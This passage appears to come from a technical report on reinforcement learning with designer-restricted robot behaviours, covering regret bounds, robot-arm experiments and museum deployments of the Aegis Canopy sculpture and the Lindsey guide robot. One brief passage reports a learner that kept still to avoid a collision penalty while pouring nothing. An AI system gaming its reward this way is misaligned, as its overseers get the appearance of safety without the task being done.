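L comes from trial and error. If the algorithm explores less as its estimates improve, L rises ever more slowly, so its average per step shrinks towards zero. (The ε-greedy robot from earlier explores at a constant rate, so its designers would have to lower ε over time to achieve this.) The other part is the shortfall of the best policy within the set, which is the same at every step and doesn't shrink with experience.

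Suppose the museum's robot has six greetings and meets 480 visitors a day, and each encounter earns a reward between 0 and 1. The designers are considering letting it perform each greeting at ten different volumes, which would make 60 choices. In simple problems of this kind, the regret from learning over T encounters with K choices grows roughly like √(KT), leaving out constants. On the first day this comes to √(6 × 480) ≈ 54 units for the small set and √(60 × 480) ≈ 170 for the large one. The extra 116 units come from trying out 54 more choices, and they average about 0.24 per encounter. The larger set therefore does better that day only if its best choice beats the best of the original six by at least that much, and a change of volume would rarely make so large a difference.

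After 100 days and 48,000 encounters, the two figures have risen to 537 and 1,697. The difference is now about 1,160 units, ten times what it was on the first day, but it is spread over 100 times as many encounters. The larger set therefore needs an advantage of only 0.024 per encounter to make up the difference. In general, the advantage it needs per encounter is (√60 − √6)/√T, where T is the number of encounters.

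If the best of the 60 choices is in fact better by 0.05 per encounter, the totals look like this:

| | 480 encounters (1 day) | 48,000 encounters (100 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Six choices: regret from learning | 54 | 537 |
| Six choices: permanent loss | 24 | 2,400 |
| Six choices: total | 78 | 2,937 |
| Sixty choices: total, all from learning | 170 | 1,697 |

The small set performs better on the first day but much worse after 100 days. The two sets draw level after about 11,200 encounters, or 23 days. A long deployment strengthens the case for a larger set because learning to use more behaviours reduces performance mostly at the start, whereas a missing behaviour reduces it every day.

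The formula describes a hard case in which the choices are unrelated, but volumes are related. If visitors dislike a greeting at volume seven, they will probably dislike it at volume eight, so a learner that shares information between neighbouring settings would lose less than 116 units to the extra choices. Change in the museum makes the larger set less worthwhile, because T is really the number of encounters for which the same choice stays best. If the mix of visitors changes every two weeks and the robot has to start again, it never gets beyond 6,720 encounters, and an advantage of 0.05 never makes up for what the robot loses by having more choices to learn about.

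Safeguards can also add to the temporary loss of performance. Fruit and Lazaric's upper bound on the regret from learning also grows with the number of situations the learner has to distinguish. The museum's robot kept a count of recent greetings, which stopped it from pestering people but raised the number of situations from 12 to 36. With everything else equal, that would multiply the bound by between 1.7 and 3.

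The permanent loss is harder to measure because it doesn't show up in the robot's own data. The robot's rewards rise and level off in much the same way whether or not the set includes the best greeting. Measuring the loss requires trying behaviours from outside the set, which is one reason to look at laboratory comparisons.

### What "best within the set" means

If designers have fixed every behaviour, the best policy within the set is the best way of choosing among them. "Best policy" becomes ambiguous when the robot also learns how to perform each behaviour. Suppose it learns its own "approach" behaviour, with a reward for reaching the visitor quickly. It will probably drive straight up and stop in front of them. If greetings work better from slightly to one side, a slower, curved approach would earn more reward overall, but the reward for approaching doesn't encourage it.

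A policy is hierarchically optimal if it is the best policy the structure permits. It is recursively optimal if each behaviour is as good as possible at its own task, regardless of what comes afterwards. The robot that drives straight up is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, accepts recursive optimality, the weaker standard, in exchange for faster learning. His algorithm reached a recursively optimal policy much faster than ordinary Q-learning, which has no hierarchy. The learner could then use the values it had learned to improve on that policy by choosing again at every step instead of letting each behaviour finish. In a public place, choosing again at every step would make the safety conditions harder to meet, as interrupting options does.

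### When designed behaviours speed up learning

The square-root formula accounts for the number of choices but not for what they do. A few badly chosen behaviours can keep a learner away from the reward for a very long time. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) showed this in a simulated building with four rooms and 104 cells. The learner started in one room, could move up, down, left or right, and earned a reward only when it reached a goal in the diagonally opposite room. The experiment then added four options, each of which took the learner to one of the doorways by the best route.

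The learner that had these options everywhere from the start did worse than the one without them, even though the options were correct and going through doorways is necessary. Until the learner first found the goal, all its estimates were equal and it chose at random. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, and every option took the learner back to a doorway. With four moves and four options to choose from, the chance of picking five moves in a row was 1 in 32, and those moves also had to lead to the goal.

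Learning sped up when the researchers removed the doorway options from the room with the goal. It was about as fast when they gave the learner only doorway options in the first three rooms and only single moves in the last. A learner with only doorway options could never have behaved optimally unless the goal was in a doorway.

Jong and colleagues also tested learners that started with very high estimates of every action's value, a common way to make them try each one. These learners performed identically with and without options, even when one option led straight to the goal, since they still had to try all the alternatives before ruling them out. This result favours replacing raw actions with options over adding options to them, because a learner can't waste time on actions it doesn't have. In another experiment, a learner that replayed its saved experience improved just as much as one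 that used the same experience to build options, so some of the benefit that researchers had credited to options may have come from reusing data.

The museum's "back away" could have the same effect as the doorway options. Suppose visitors respond well only after the robot has turned, greeted them and approached, in that order. A waiting robot that picks at random will do this once in 125 attempts with all five behaviours available, but once in eight under the earlier ordering rules. Designers may have written those rules to avoid startling people, but the rules also bring the robot to its first useful reward about sixteen times sooner. This works only because the designers guessed the right order. If visitors preferred the robot to stay silent and let them come closer, the same rules would steer it away from the reward.

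The length of each behaviour matters as well as when it is available. Longer behaviours mean fewer decisions, and in Fruit and Lazaric's analysis this can reduce regret even when the robot has as many options as it had raw actions. They took a square grid d cells wide and replaced each single step with an option that continues in the same direction for a random number of steps, up to m. For large grids, this multiplies their bound on regret by about

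(1 + 2m²/d) × √(2/(m + 1))

With d = 400 and m = 10, the factor is 0.64, so the bound falls by about a third. With m = 40 it is 1.99, so the bound doubles, because the learner keeps overshooting the places it needs to reach. In the paper's simulations, actual regret also fell at first as options got longer, then rose above its level without options. Random stopping also mattered. If every option moved exactly m steps, the learner might find no direct way to reach the next cell, and no value of m met the paper's condition for an improvement. By analogy, an "approach" behaviour that always covers two metres is less useful to a learning robot than one that can stop early.

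In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) separate the difficulty of finding a reward from the difficulty of learning from experience once it has been found. They measure the second difficulty by multiplying the number of available actions by the average length of the shortest solution. Suppose a robot has five actions and needs six of them on average, which gives 30. If designers add three ready-made sequences that cut the average to four, the robot has eight actions and the product rises to 32, so learning is slightly harder by this measure. The sequences may still help the robot find the reward. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and conclude that packaged behaviours are better suited to helping exploration than the learning that follows.

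They also prove that in some environments, where the solutions have little in common, adding fixed sequences makes both exploration and learning from experience harder whichever sequences the designers choose, because no sequence is useful often enough to be worth adding. In tests on two grid worlds, a sliding puzzle and a small Rubik's cube, each with 31 different sets of added sequences, the best set helped less where solutions shared less structure. The theory covers environments without chance and keeps all the original actions, so it applies only loosely to a museum robot whose designers have removed the raw commands. Removing them reduces the number of actions as well as the number of steps, which is a large advantage. But shared structure still matters. A ready-made sequence of turning, greeting and approaching saves the robot many trials if it suits most visitors, but very few if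 every group needs different handling.

Designers have little general guidance on how to choose behaviours well. Researchers have studied hierarchies of behaviour for decades, but Klissarov and colleagues still describe it as unclear what good structure is and which problems it helps with.

### Comparisons in the laboratory

Several groups have compared designed action spaces with rawer ones on robot arms. In most of these studies, the "raw" actions are small hand movements or target joint speeds, which a built-in controller converts into motor commands. The gap between designed behaviours and direct motor control may therefore be larger than these studies measured.

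In *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (2021), Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov wrote a small library of movements such as lifting, pushing and grasping from above. The robot chose a movement and its settings. Grasping from above takes four numbers: two for the position, one for how far to reach down and one for how far to close the gripper. The robot saw camera images and received a reward only when it completed the task. All training took place in simulation.

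On six kitchen tasks, each tested with three learning algorithms, the robot finished training with a higher success rate using the designed movements than using raw control in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and with an equal rate in two. The clearest difference was on a hinged cabinet, which the robot learned to open every time with the designed movements and never with raw control, whichever algorithm it used. On a set of 50 other manipulation tasks, after three days of training, the robot had solved 43 with the designed movements and 21 with raw control, although the 43 seem to include some on which it had only made progress. Each kitchen success rate comes from only 15 trials, which is enough to establish a difference between never and always succeeding, but not a much smaller one.

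Dalal and colleagues point out that it is hard to count samples fairly when comparing designed movements with raw actions. One designed movement took between 100 and 300 low-level steps. Counting each movement as one sample makes the designed set look extremely efficient, while counting every low-level step ignores the time the robot saves by running its policy less often. In their test on a real arm, the robot completed each attempt 32 times faster with designed movements than with raw actions. When they counted low-level steps in the simulated kitchen, the gap narrowed, but the designed movements still did best on every task. In a museum, the natural unit to count would be visitors, and a robot that needs few decisions to learn may still need many visitors.

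#### Shared control templates

The most direct evidence on safety and speed together comes from Padalkar's (2026) dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. Padalkar used shared control templates, which he and his colleagues had developed so that people with disabilities could steer a robot arm with a few simple inputs. He replaced the person with a learning algorithm.

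A template divides a task into phases. For pouring a drink, the robot first carries the flask towards the mug, then tilts it on the way, then pours. In each phase, the learner supplies three numbers, and the template converts them into a full hand movement, which would otherwise take six numbers to specify. While the robot is carrying the flask, for example, the learner can move it but can't tip it. The template also enforces limits, such as staying above the table, and measures how far the robot is from the next phase. That distance can serve as a ready-made reward for progress.

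Padalkar compared learning with and without the template on a simulated arm, using two ping-pong balls in place of liquid. He gave some learners a sparse reward, which arrives only at the end of the attempt apart from a small charge for large movements. Others had a shaped reward, which also gives credit for progress. For each combination he ran ten training sessions of up to 1,400 attempts with each of two algorithms, SAC and TQC. On average the learners needed about this many attempts to master the task:

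| Action space and reward | SAC | TQC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, sparse reward | Did not learn it | Did not learn it |
| Raw, shaped reward | 1,200 | 700 |
| Template, sparse reward | 600 | 1,000 |
| Template, shaped reward | 250 | 250 |

With a shaped reward, the robot needed between a fifth and about a third as many attempts to learn with the template as with raw control. With the template, it had no collisions and spilled only a little at first. Without the template, the SAC learner typically collided with something in 12 per cent of attempts under the sparse reward and 20 per cent under the shaped one. The TQC learner collided in only 2 to 5 per cent, largely because in many sessions the robot had learned to stay still, which avoided the collision penalty but poured nothing.

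Using the template, a real robot arm learned to pour in an average of 65 attempts, or about 16 minutes excluding equipment resets, with no collisions. In another experiment, it took about 17 minutes to learn to press a clamp's five pegs into holes in a table. The template kept the clamp within a box 8 millimetres wide and let the learner work out how to move inside it. Padalkar didn't run raw control on the real robot because the collisions would have caused too much wear, so the comparison of learning speeds comes only from simulation.

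These times don't include the work of designing the template. Padalkar admits that this can be cumbersome for a new task, but argues that designing a good shaped reward takes similar effort. His own shaped reward for raw pouring needed the same phases, thresholds and limits as the template, but the robot had to break the limits to learn them. His argument is strong for tasks where designers know the constraints, but weaker for a greeting, where an engineer can specify a safe distance but has no equivalent knowledge of what makes people stop and talk.

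The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the action space. Ibarz and colleagues report that robots typically learned simple tasks, such as opening a door or stacking toy bricks, in two to four hours, whether their actions were motor torques or hand positions. One brick-stacking experiment took a little over two hours with an algorithm that had no model of the robot's surroundings, while a comparable one took about ten minutes with an algorithm that learned such a model. A museum whose robot learns too slowly might therefore gain more from a better algorithm than from a shorter list of behaviours.

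### Where raw control overtakes

Even in these experiments, rawer control sometimes performed better. With SAC, Dalal's robot learned to operate a light switch with 86 per cent success using raw actions and 67 per cent using designed movements. The difference is about three trials in 15, so it may be due to chance. In Padalkar's table, TQC took 700 attempts with raw control and a shaped reward, but 1,000 with the template and a sparse reward. The good reward made up for the poor action space in learning speed, but the robot with raw control still spilled and collided far more often while learning.

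More training also narrows the gap. When Dalal and colleagues asked the robot to complete four kitchen tasks in a single attempt, it eventually completed nearly three on average using raw control. With the designed movements, it reached three much sooner and was still improving. This resembles the early part of the regret example, where the smaller set leads because the larger one's benefits don't yet outweigh its drawbacks.

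Lower-level control overtakes higher-level control most clearly in walking robots. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which four-legged robots learned from fewer samples when the policy set target positions for the joints, but ended up walking better when it controlled motor torques. Similarly, in two-legged robots, torque policies needed more training but transferred better from simulation to the real machine. Lower-level control is not always better in the end, however. In a simulated two-joint arm, torque control performed worst of the three methods tested.

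Their own experiment compared four ways of commanding a real seven-joint arm that had trained in simulation. Commanding target joint speeds gave the smoothest movement and the best final performance, both for picking up a block and for pushing it. The methods that specified where the hand should go did less well, although they give the learner a more convenient description of the task. All four methods work at a much lower level than a designed behaviour, so the result is little evidence about lists of greetings, but it does show that a description that is convenient for people can be worse for the robot. The researchers also restricted the winning method by hand before using it on the real arm, reducing its speed commands for the picking task to a fifth of their simulated values.

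Azimi and colleagues remark that the number of samples matters mainly if it affects training time. In simulation, a robot can practise in thousands of copies of the same room at once, so it can get enough practice to use a large action space and benefit from it in the long term. A museum robot can't do this without a good simulation of visitors, so the conditions that let raw control outperform expert-designed behaviours in the laboratory are mostly missing in public.

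Some tasks may need finer control even when data are scarce. Dalal's designed movements run to the end once started, so the robot can't adjust them partway through. To move its hand in a circle, it would have to string together many short movements, whereas a policy with raw control could correct its course at every step. The library included a fallback that passed on a raw movement command, but this too held one target until its time was up. Padalkar likewise considers his templates less suitable for juggling, catching a ball in a cup or walking.

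A greeting robot has a milder version of this problem. If it should slow its wave when a visitor hesitates, or look away when they do, a fixed three-second routine can't adjust while it runs, and choosing a better time to start it only partly makes up for that. The laboratory results may also understate the permanent loss for such a robot. Pouring a drink and opening a cabinet either succeed or fail, so once a designed set of behaviours achieves them every time, a larger set can add almost nothing. Engagement varies by degree, so a robot whose approved greetings all work reasonably well could still be far from the best possible greeting.

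## What happened when a museum sculpture learned within its designers' limits?

In September and October 2018, a sculpture at the Royal Ontario Museum in Toronto learned from its visitors for about an hour each weekday afternoon. The learning algorithm could adjust only the timing and strength of behaviours that architects had already designed. *Learning to Engage with Interactive Systems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) compared these sessions with others in which the sculpture followed the architects' script unchanged. While the sculpture was learning, visitors spent nearly twice as much time reaching towards it or standing very close to it. Laboratory comparisons on robot arms could not test how the public would respond, because no members of the public were present.

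### The canopy and its script

The sculpture, called Aegis Canopy, hung about 1.8 metres above the floor in an exhibition that more than 60,000 people toured. It couldn't move towards anyone, so it posed fewer hazards than a robot on wheels. It had 192 actuators, eight in each of its 24 nodes: six plastic fronds that curled when a voltage made a wire contract, a "moth" whose flaps trembled when a small motor vibrated, and a bright LED under a flask of coloured liquid. Each node also had an infrared sensor that measured the distance to the nearest person. Separate software ran the sculpture's eight speakers.

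When someone came near a sensor, that node's moth began to flutter. The LED started to brighten 1.5 seconds later, and the fronds curled one after another. After 1.8 seconds the neighbouring nodes did the same, and the response spread to the edges of the canopy. If nobody triggered a sensor for a while, lights, moths and fronds came on at random. Every two to four minutes, a wave of light also swept along the canopy.

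Seventeen numbers controlled this script, and the learner could set 11 of them:

| Setting | Architects' value | Learner's range |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach full strength (moths and LEDs separately) | 1.5 s | 0–5 s |
| Time at full strength (moths and LEDs separately) | 1 s | 0–5 s |
| Time to fade (moths and LEDs separately) | 2.5 s | 0–5 s |
| Maximum strength | 78% | 0–100% |
| Delay between the moth and the LED | 1.5 s | 0–5 s |
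| Delay between one frond and the next | 0.3 s | 0–5 s |
| Delay before neighbouring nodes respond | 1.8 s | 0–5 s |
| Time between choosing fronds to move when nobody is near | 0.7 s | 1–5 s |

The other six settings controlled the background activity and the sweeps of light. The researchers withheld them because a change might take effect only after the learner had moved on to new settings, and it would then attribute the visitors' reaction to those. This part of the restriction was meant to make learning easier and had nothing to do with safety.

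The wires that moved the fronds could overheat, so the architects gave each one a fixed voltage and made it cool before it could contract again. In this mode the learner could change the delay between fronds, but it could not alter the voltage or shorten the cooling time. These limits protected the sculpture but not the people under it. They held however badly the learner behaved, as in the safety proof for designed options.

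Elsewhere the limits were loose enough that the learner could turn the lights off entirely or make them come on at once. Taking only the lowest and highest value of each setting gives 2,048 combinations. Watching them all for ten seconds each would take about six hours, but the paper describes no such test. The learner could never reproduce the architects' script exactly, because the script fixed one setting at 0.7 seconds and the learner could not set it below 1 second.

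### How the learner used the sensors

Every two seconds, the software averaged 20 readings from each sensor and put them on a scale from 0 (nobody within 80 centimetres) to 1 (somebody 10 centimetres away). The 24 averages made up the state, and the reward for an action was the sum of the next 24 averages.

If three visitors stand under the canopy and each raises one sensor to 0.1, the reward is 0.3. If one of them then reaches up and raises a sensor to 0.7, the reward becomes 0.9, the same as for nine visitors standing still. Meng and colleagues intended to reward both attendance and active involvement. They used infrared sensors because the gallery's changing light made it hard to read faces or poses from video, visitors blocked one another from view, and privacy rules might have kept them from using camera data at all. However, the infrared sensors would not register a child less than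 about a metre tall, and one parent lifted up a child who could not reach.

The sculpture learned from this reward using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The update rule for options compares the estimated values of all the options in the next state. Combinations of 11 continuous settings cannot all be compared this way, since even ten levels per setting would give 100 billion of them. DDPG instead uses two neural networks. The actor, μ, takes the 24 sensor values and produces the 11 settings. The critic, Q, takes both the sensor values and the settings and estimates the total discounted reward that will follow.

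The software stored every experience: the sensor values, the settings chosen, the reward, and the sensor values afterwards. After every ten actions it trained both networks 20 times, each time on 64 stored experiences drawn at random. For each experience it computed a target for the critic:

y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′))

Here r is the reward and s′ is the new sensor values. Q′ and μ′ are copies of the two networks, updated slowly to keep the target stable during training. If the reward is 0.9 and the copies estimate the value of what comes next as 80, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.1. If the critic's estimate was 79, training moves it towards 80.1. With this γ, a reward that arrives a minute later still counts for 74 per cent of its value.

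The algorithm then uses the critic to improve the actor. It calculates how the critic's estimate would change if each setting were slightly higher or lower, and adjusts the actor to produce settings with a higher estimate. For example, if the critic's estimate is higher for longer fades when two people stand at the left-hand edge, the actor will produce longer fades in that situation.

To explore, the software made small random changes to the actor's weights. Unlike ε-greedy selection, this changes the whole policy a little at a time. The software adjusted the size of these changes so that they moved the settings by about 5 per cent of their range.

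The learner took one action every two seconds, or about 27,000 actions in 15 hours. The same algorithm had needed up to 100,000 steps to reach the best policy in a simple simulator where visitors always walked towards the brightest lights, although there it controlled every actuator directly. Museum visitors are much less consistent, so the learner probably didn't come close to the best policy.

DDPG also tends to overestimate the value of actions, because the actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are too high. In *Learning to Engage*, a doctoral dissertation that grew out of the project, Meng (2023) developed versions of DDPG that use several steps of rewards in each of the critic's training targets. These versions overestimated much less, learned faster and performed better in the end. Meng also replaced the hand-written reward with one learned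 from people's preferences about which behaviour was more engaging, though only in simulation.

### Three weeks in the gallery

Each day, the researchers randomly assigned the modes to slots of 60 or 90 minutes between 1 and 4 p.m. The script ran for 15.5 hours over 14 days, and the restricted learner for 15 hours over 13 days. The learner continued training the same networks from one day to the next. Running both modes on the same afternoons was a good choice because a rainy day or a school holiday would affect them both.

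The researchers used video to estimate the number of people in the area and found no significant difference between modes (p = 0.92). A larger crowd in one mode is therefore unlikely to explain the other results.

The average "active interaction" per minute was almost twice as high with the learner as with the script. Meng and colleagues calculated this measure by counting the sensor readings that showed something within 35 centimetres, then dividing by the number of readings per second. The result is closer to a duration than to a count of gestures, so one visitor who holds a hand near a sensor for ten seconds adds twice as much as five visitors who each wave for one second. Average sensor readings were also higher with the learner, but the difference came from the top quarter of the data, and the two modes looked much the same in the rest.

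The paper gives averages and standard errors for these measures but no significance tests, which would have been hard to do well. Each mode had about 900 minutes of data, but the same people were often present from one minute to the next, and visitors copied one another. One man could not work out how to interact until he saw a woman raise her hand and the canopy respond. A security guard showed a girl what to do, and her two friends joined in, but they misunderstood and touched the sensors directly. A group like that can produce several minutes of active interaction whatever the settings. The 13 or 14 daily sessions are a more realistic sample size than 900 minutes, and a few lively groups may account for some of the difference.

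#### What visitors reported

On three of the days, researchers asked visitors to fill in the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of 24 five-point scales for rating robots. They recruited only people who had interacted with a single mode, 15 with the learner and 14 with the script. The learner scored 4.48 for likeability and the script 4.09 (p = 0.05). The two modes did not differ significantly in how humanlike, alive, intelligent or safe the canopy seemed.

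The likeability result is weaker than it looks. The reported statistic, t(25) = −1.69, gives a p-value of 0.05 only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.10. The questionnaire also had five categories, and if these were independent and the modes did not differ, there would still be a 23 per cent chance of at least one category reaching 0.05. The gap of 0.39 points is fairly large compared with the spread of the answers, so there may well be a real effect, but 29 people are too few to establish it.

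Lin (2020), who built the restricted learner, analysed the same answers differently in a master's thesis, *Spatially-Distributed Interactive Behaviour Generation for Architecture-Scale Systems Based on Reinforcement Learning*. The thesis compares how many people gave the top score on each question. The learner did better on five of the 24 questions at a confidence level above 90 per cent. Four of these were about likeability, and the fifth asked whether the canopy seemed inert or interactive. At that threshold, two or three such results would be expected by chance.

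The answers about perceived safety were the least usable. Cronbach's alpha measures how far people's answers to a group of related questions rise and fall together, and the lowest acceptable value is usually 0.7. For perceived safety, it was 0.52 with the script and 0.27 with the learner, so an average of these answers means very little. The lack of a significant difference is therefore no evidence that the learning canopy felt as safe as the scripted one. The study also did not measure how often visitors were startled, and no researcher was present on the days without surveys.

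### Learning or variety?

The script used the same settings every time the canopy responded to visitors, while the learner could change them every two seconds. Visitors may have reached up more often because the canopy had learned what they liked, or because it was less repetitive. A policy that picked settings at random within the same ranges would have helped separate these explanations. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test one and can't be certain what caused the difference.

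In the trend lines for average sensor readings, the script was ahead for the first couple of days and the learner was ahead after 25 September, as one would expect if it was learning. For active interaction, however, the learner was ahead from the very beginning. Learning can hardly explain that lead, because the learner's networks had started from random values and had almost no experience of visitors at that point.

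The lead in active interaction grew, but Lin also reports that the number of visitors rose during the study, which could widen the gap without any learning. If one mode always produces twice as much active interaction per visitor as the other, averages of 10 and 20 on a quiet day become 15 and 30 on a day with 50% more visitors. The gap grows from 10 to 15, although neither mode has improved.

The timing of the survey is also a problem. The learner's recorded actions begin on 17 September, and the surveys took place on the 18th, 20th and 27th. Visitors on the first survey day met a learner with about an hour of experience. If they preferred it to the script, most of the reason must have been something other than what it had learned.

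The learner also used a wide range of settings every day, and no type of action had become dominant by the end. The researchers sorted its actions into six groups. One group was slower and smoother than the script, and the learner seemed to use it more on 26 September and on two days in October. In another, which was common on 24 September, the lights and moths came on more abruptly. A third was close to the architects' own settings. Meng and colleagues think the learner was continuously adapting to changing visitors, but noisy rewards could also have made it drift in this way.

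Besides the random policy, two other comparisons would have been useful. The researchers could have replayed the learner's settings from an earlier day, which would have kept the variety but removed any response to the visitors present. They could also have tried the script with different fixed values, in case the architects' defaults were not very good. Each comparison would have used some of the three hours available per afternoon, and the study was already short of time.

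The published explanation of the result has also changed. The abstract of the first version, Meng's (2019) *Learning to Engage with Interactive Systems*, attributed the higher engagement and likeability to adaptable behaviours "within a perceivable and understandable range". The abstract of the journal version, by Meng, Lin and colleagues, refers instead to "an expert-designed action space". The experiment didn't vary either of these. The only learner analysed worked within the architects' ranges, so its results can't show how much those ranges contributed.

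### A thunderstorm from approved parts

At times the lights ran quickly back and forth across the ceiling from node to node, while the fronds and moths moved with them. Meng and colleagues compare the effect to a thunderstorm. The architects had designed each node's response and the way it spread, but not this effect. Shorter delays between nodes could explain much of the difference from the architects' version. A response takes nine seconds to travel five nodes with the architects' delay of 1.8 seconds, but only half a second with a delay of 0.1 seconds.

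The researchers regard the storm as a success, and for an artwork it probably was. But designers could miss a pattern like this if they checked each behaviour separately. The ranges allowed a light to brighten instantly, stay at full strength for no time and fade instantly, so a flash had no minimum length. Fast flashing can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. The paper mentions no such incident, and the hardware may have kept the canopy from flashing that fast, but the ranges didn't rule it out. To do that, designers would need to limit the number of flashes per second, which depends on several settings at once.

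### The missing comparison with raw control

The researchers also ran two learning systems that controlled the 192 actuators directly. One used a single algorithm and the other a group of learners that shared the work. These could have shown whether the architects' restriction helped or hindered learning with the public. But each ran for only four hours, spread over four days, and only four visitors completed the survey for the first system and three for the second. Meng and colleagues left both out of their results because they had been unable to run them for long enough.

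Lin's thesis omits the survey answers for both because there were so few, and notes that one day's data from the single learner was corrupted. The abstract of Meng's dissertation reports only the comparison between the restricted learner and the script. None of these accounts reports how visitors responded to raw control, or whether it alarmed them more than the restricted version did.

A longer trial would not have isolated the effect of the restricted action space either, because the two learners also explored differently. According to Lin, the single raw learner began each day with a 50 per cent chance of exploring at random, which then fell to 5 per cent. The restricted learner explored through small changes to its network. If visitors had preferred one of them, the reason might have been the action space or the amount of random behaviour.

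Lin compared restricted and raw control in simulation, using a simplified canopy without moths. The restricted learner had 11 settings, as in the museum, and the raw learner controlled 168 actuators. A third policy sent random commands to all 168. Each test consisted of five runs of 25,000 steps, about as many actions as the restricted learner took in the museum.

The result depended on what the simulated visitors liked. In one version, they walked towards bright lights. With one visitor, the raw learner earned close to the maximum reward by keeping lights on. The restricted learner earned much less because the architects' script always made a light fade after it had brightened. No choice of settings could change that, so more training would not have helped.

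In the other version, visitors liked lights that alternated between dim and bright and stayed in each state for at least a second, as the architects' behaviours already did. With five visitors, the restricted learner came close to the maximum and beat the raw learner, while random commands did worst. The restricted learner also drew each visitor to a different node. Lin thinks this may have happened because the response spread from node to node. With one visitor, the two learners did about equally well when they explored in the same way.

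These runs make it more plausible that 27,000 actions were enough to learn something useful in the museum, but the simulated visitors had a single, unchanging taste and knew how to interact from the start. When Lin gave them up to a 30 per cent chance of heading for a random place instead, rewards fell and the algorithm learned less well. The random policy in these simulations also used raw commands, so they didn't test random choices within the architects' ranges either.

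## What did a museum guide robot learn when it could only rearrange its tours?

Lindsey is a wheeled robot that guides visitors around the archaeology gallery of The Collection, a free public museum in Lincoln, England. For eight weeks from December 2021, it learned what order to show the exhibits in and when to tell visitors more. *Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) reports that visitors saw 22.8 per cent more exhibits per tour in those weeks than when the robot followed a fixed script, and were over 30 per cent more likely to finish the tour. Unlike the canopy in Toronto, which hung above its visitors, Lindsey drove among them, and its learning algorithm decided where it went next.

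Robots had learned from museum visitors before. In the late 1990s, a robot called Minerva gave tours of a Smithsonian museum in Washington for two weeks. It covered more than 44 kilometres at up to 1.63 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, according to Thrun, Beetz and colleagues (2000) in *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*. Schulte, Rosenberg and Thrun (1999), in *Spontaneous Short-term Interaction with Mobile Robots in Public Places*, describe its motorised face, its apparent moods and how it learned to interact with people. Minerva chose from a small set of facial expressions and sounds, and learned which attracted visitors. A bad choice might put somebody off, but it didn't change the robot's route.

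### The eleven actions

The researchers and the museum's staff devised four tours for Lindsey, on death, tools, religion and art. The death tour has six exhibits and the others have five. Visitors start a tour from the robot's touchscreen. During the study, the learning algorithm then chose among 11 actions, and a table fixed which could follow which:

| After this action | The robot may next |
|---|---|
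| Do nothing | Do nothing again, or describe the tour |
| Describe the tour | Go to any exhibit on the tour |
| Go to an exhibit (six actions, one per exhibit) | Describe the exhibit |
| Describe the exhibit | Describe it further, go to an exhibit it has not yet visited, or end the tour |
| Describe it further | Go to an exhibit it has not yet visited, or end the tour |
| End the tour | Do nothing |

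These actions are options, as defined earlier. Each lasts from seconds to minutes and includes rules for handling failures. Visitors could stop the tour or walk away at any point.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide wrote the table to keep the tours sensible. For example, a guide should not describe an exhibit before reaching it or take people to the same one twice. Physical safety depended on bumpers with collision sensors around the base and two emergency buttons that cut power to the motors, none of which the learner controlled.

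Once a tour is under way, the table allows the robot only to choose the next exhibit, say more about the current one, or end the tour, which it may do as early as the first stop. It has no action for asking a question, shortening a description or waiting for someone who has fallen behind, so it could not learn to do any of these.

### Few actions, many tours

A complete five-stop tour can visit its exhibits in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The robot can give or skip the extra description at each stop, which makes 2⁵ = 32 patterns and 120 × 32 = 3,840 versions of the tour. The six-stop death tour has 720 × 64 = 46,080 versions. The script had one order for each tour, although visitors could already produce any of the 32 patterns by asking to hear more.

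Nobody could watch all 3,840 versions beforehand. If each tour took 20 minutes, they would fill about 213 of the museum's six-hour opening days. The safety argument for options is that designers can check the parts instead of every whole tour. A scripted five-stop tour includes four journeys between exhibits. If the stops can come in any order, there are 20 possible journeys (five starting points, each with four destinations). Engineers can test 20 journeys in an afternoon. Lindsey also took visitors to single exhibits on request, so it had probably driven many of these routes already.

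Even if every journey is safe, a route that crosses the gallery four times may exhaust a visitor on crutches. Changing the order of the scripted descriptions may also confuse people, for instance if one refers back to an exhibit they have not seen.

The robot could learn from a manageable number of tours because its state left out most of their history. The state consisted of:

- whether it had visited each of the six possible exhibits
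- which of the four tours it was giving
- its previous action
- whether visitors' engagement during that action was low, medium or high
- whether the tour was still running, had ended, or had lost its visitors, who might have stopped it or simply left

These values give 33,792 combinations, many of which can never occur. The state records which exhibits the robot has visited but not their order. All six orders of the first three stops therefore lead to the same state, and what the robot learns from one order also applies to the others.

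This compact state left out the robot's position. Once the robot had described two exhibits, its state was the same whichever of them it was standing beside, because the previous action was "describe the exhibit" in both cases. The navigation software tracked the robot's position, but the learner could not use it to pick the nearer of two remaining exhibits. The state also left out the number of visitors, their ages and how crowded the gallery was.

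### One score for a whole group

The reward came from a neural network that estimated visitors' engagement from the robot's head camera. Del Duchetto, Baxter and Hanheide had trained it on videos of Lindsey's tours, as described in *Are you still with me?* (2020). Three people watched the videos and used a joystick to rate, moment by moment, how engaged the visitors seemed. They rated 5 hours and 50 minutes of distinct footage showing 227 people, 39 per cent of them children or teenagers. The network learned to give the whole group in view a single score between 0 and 1.

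The raters agreed moderately well. When the researchers smoothed the ratings over one second, the average rank correlation between raters was 0.56, where 1 would mean that they ranked every moment in the same order. With smoothing over 26 seconds, it rose to 0.72. An average over a long description is therefore more reliable than a reading from one moment, which suits a robot whose actions often take a minute or more. The network also worked on recordings of a different robot in another setting.

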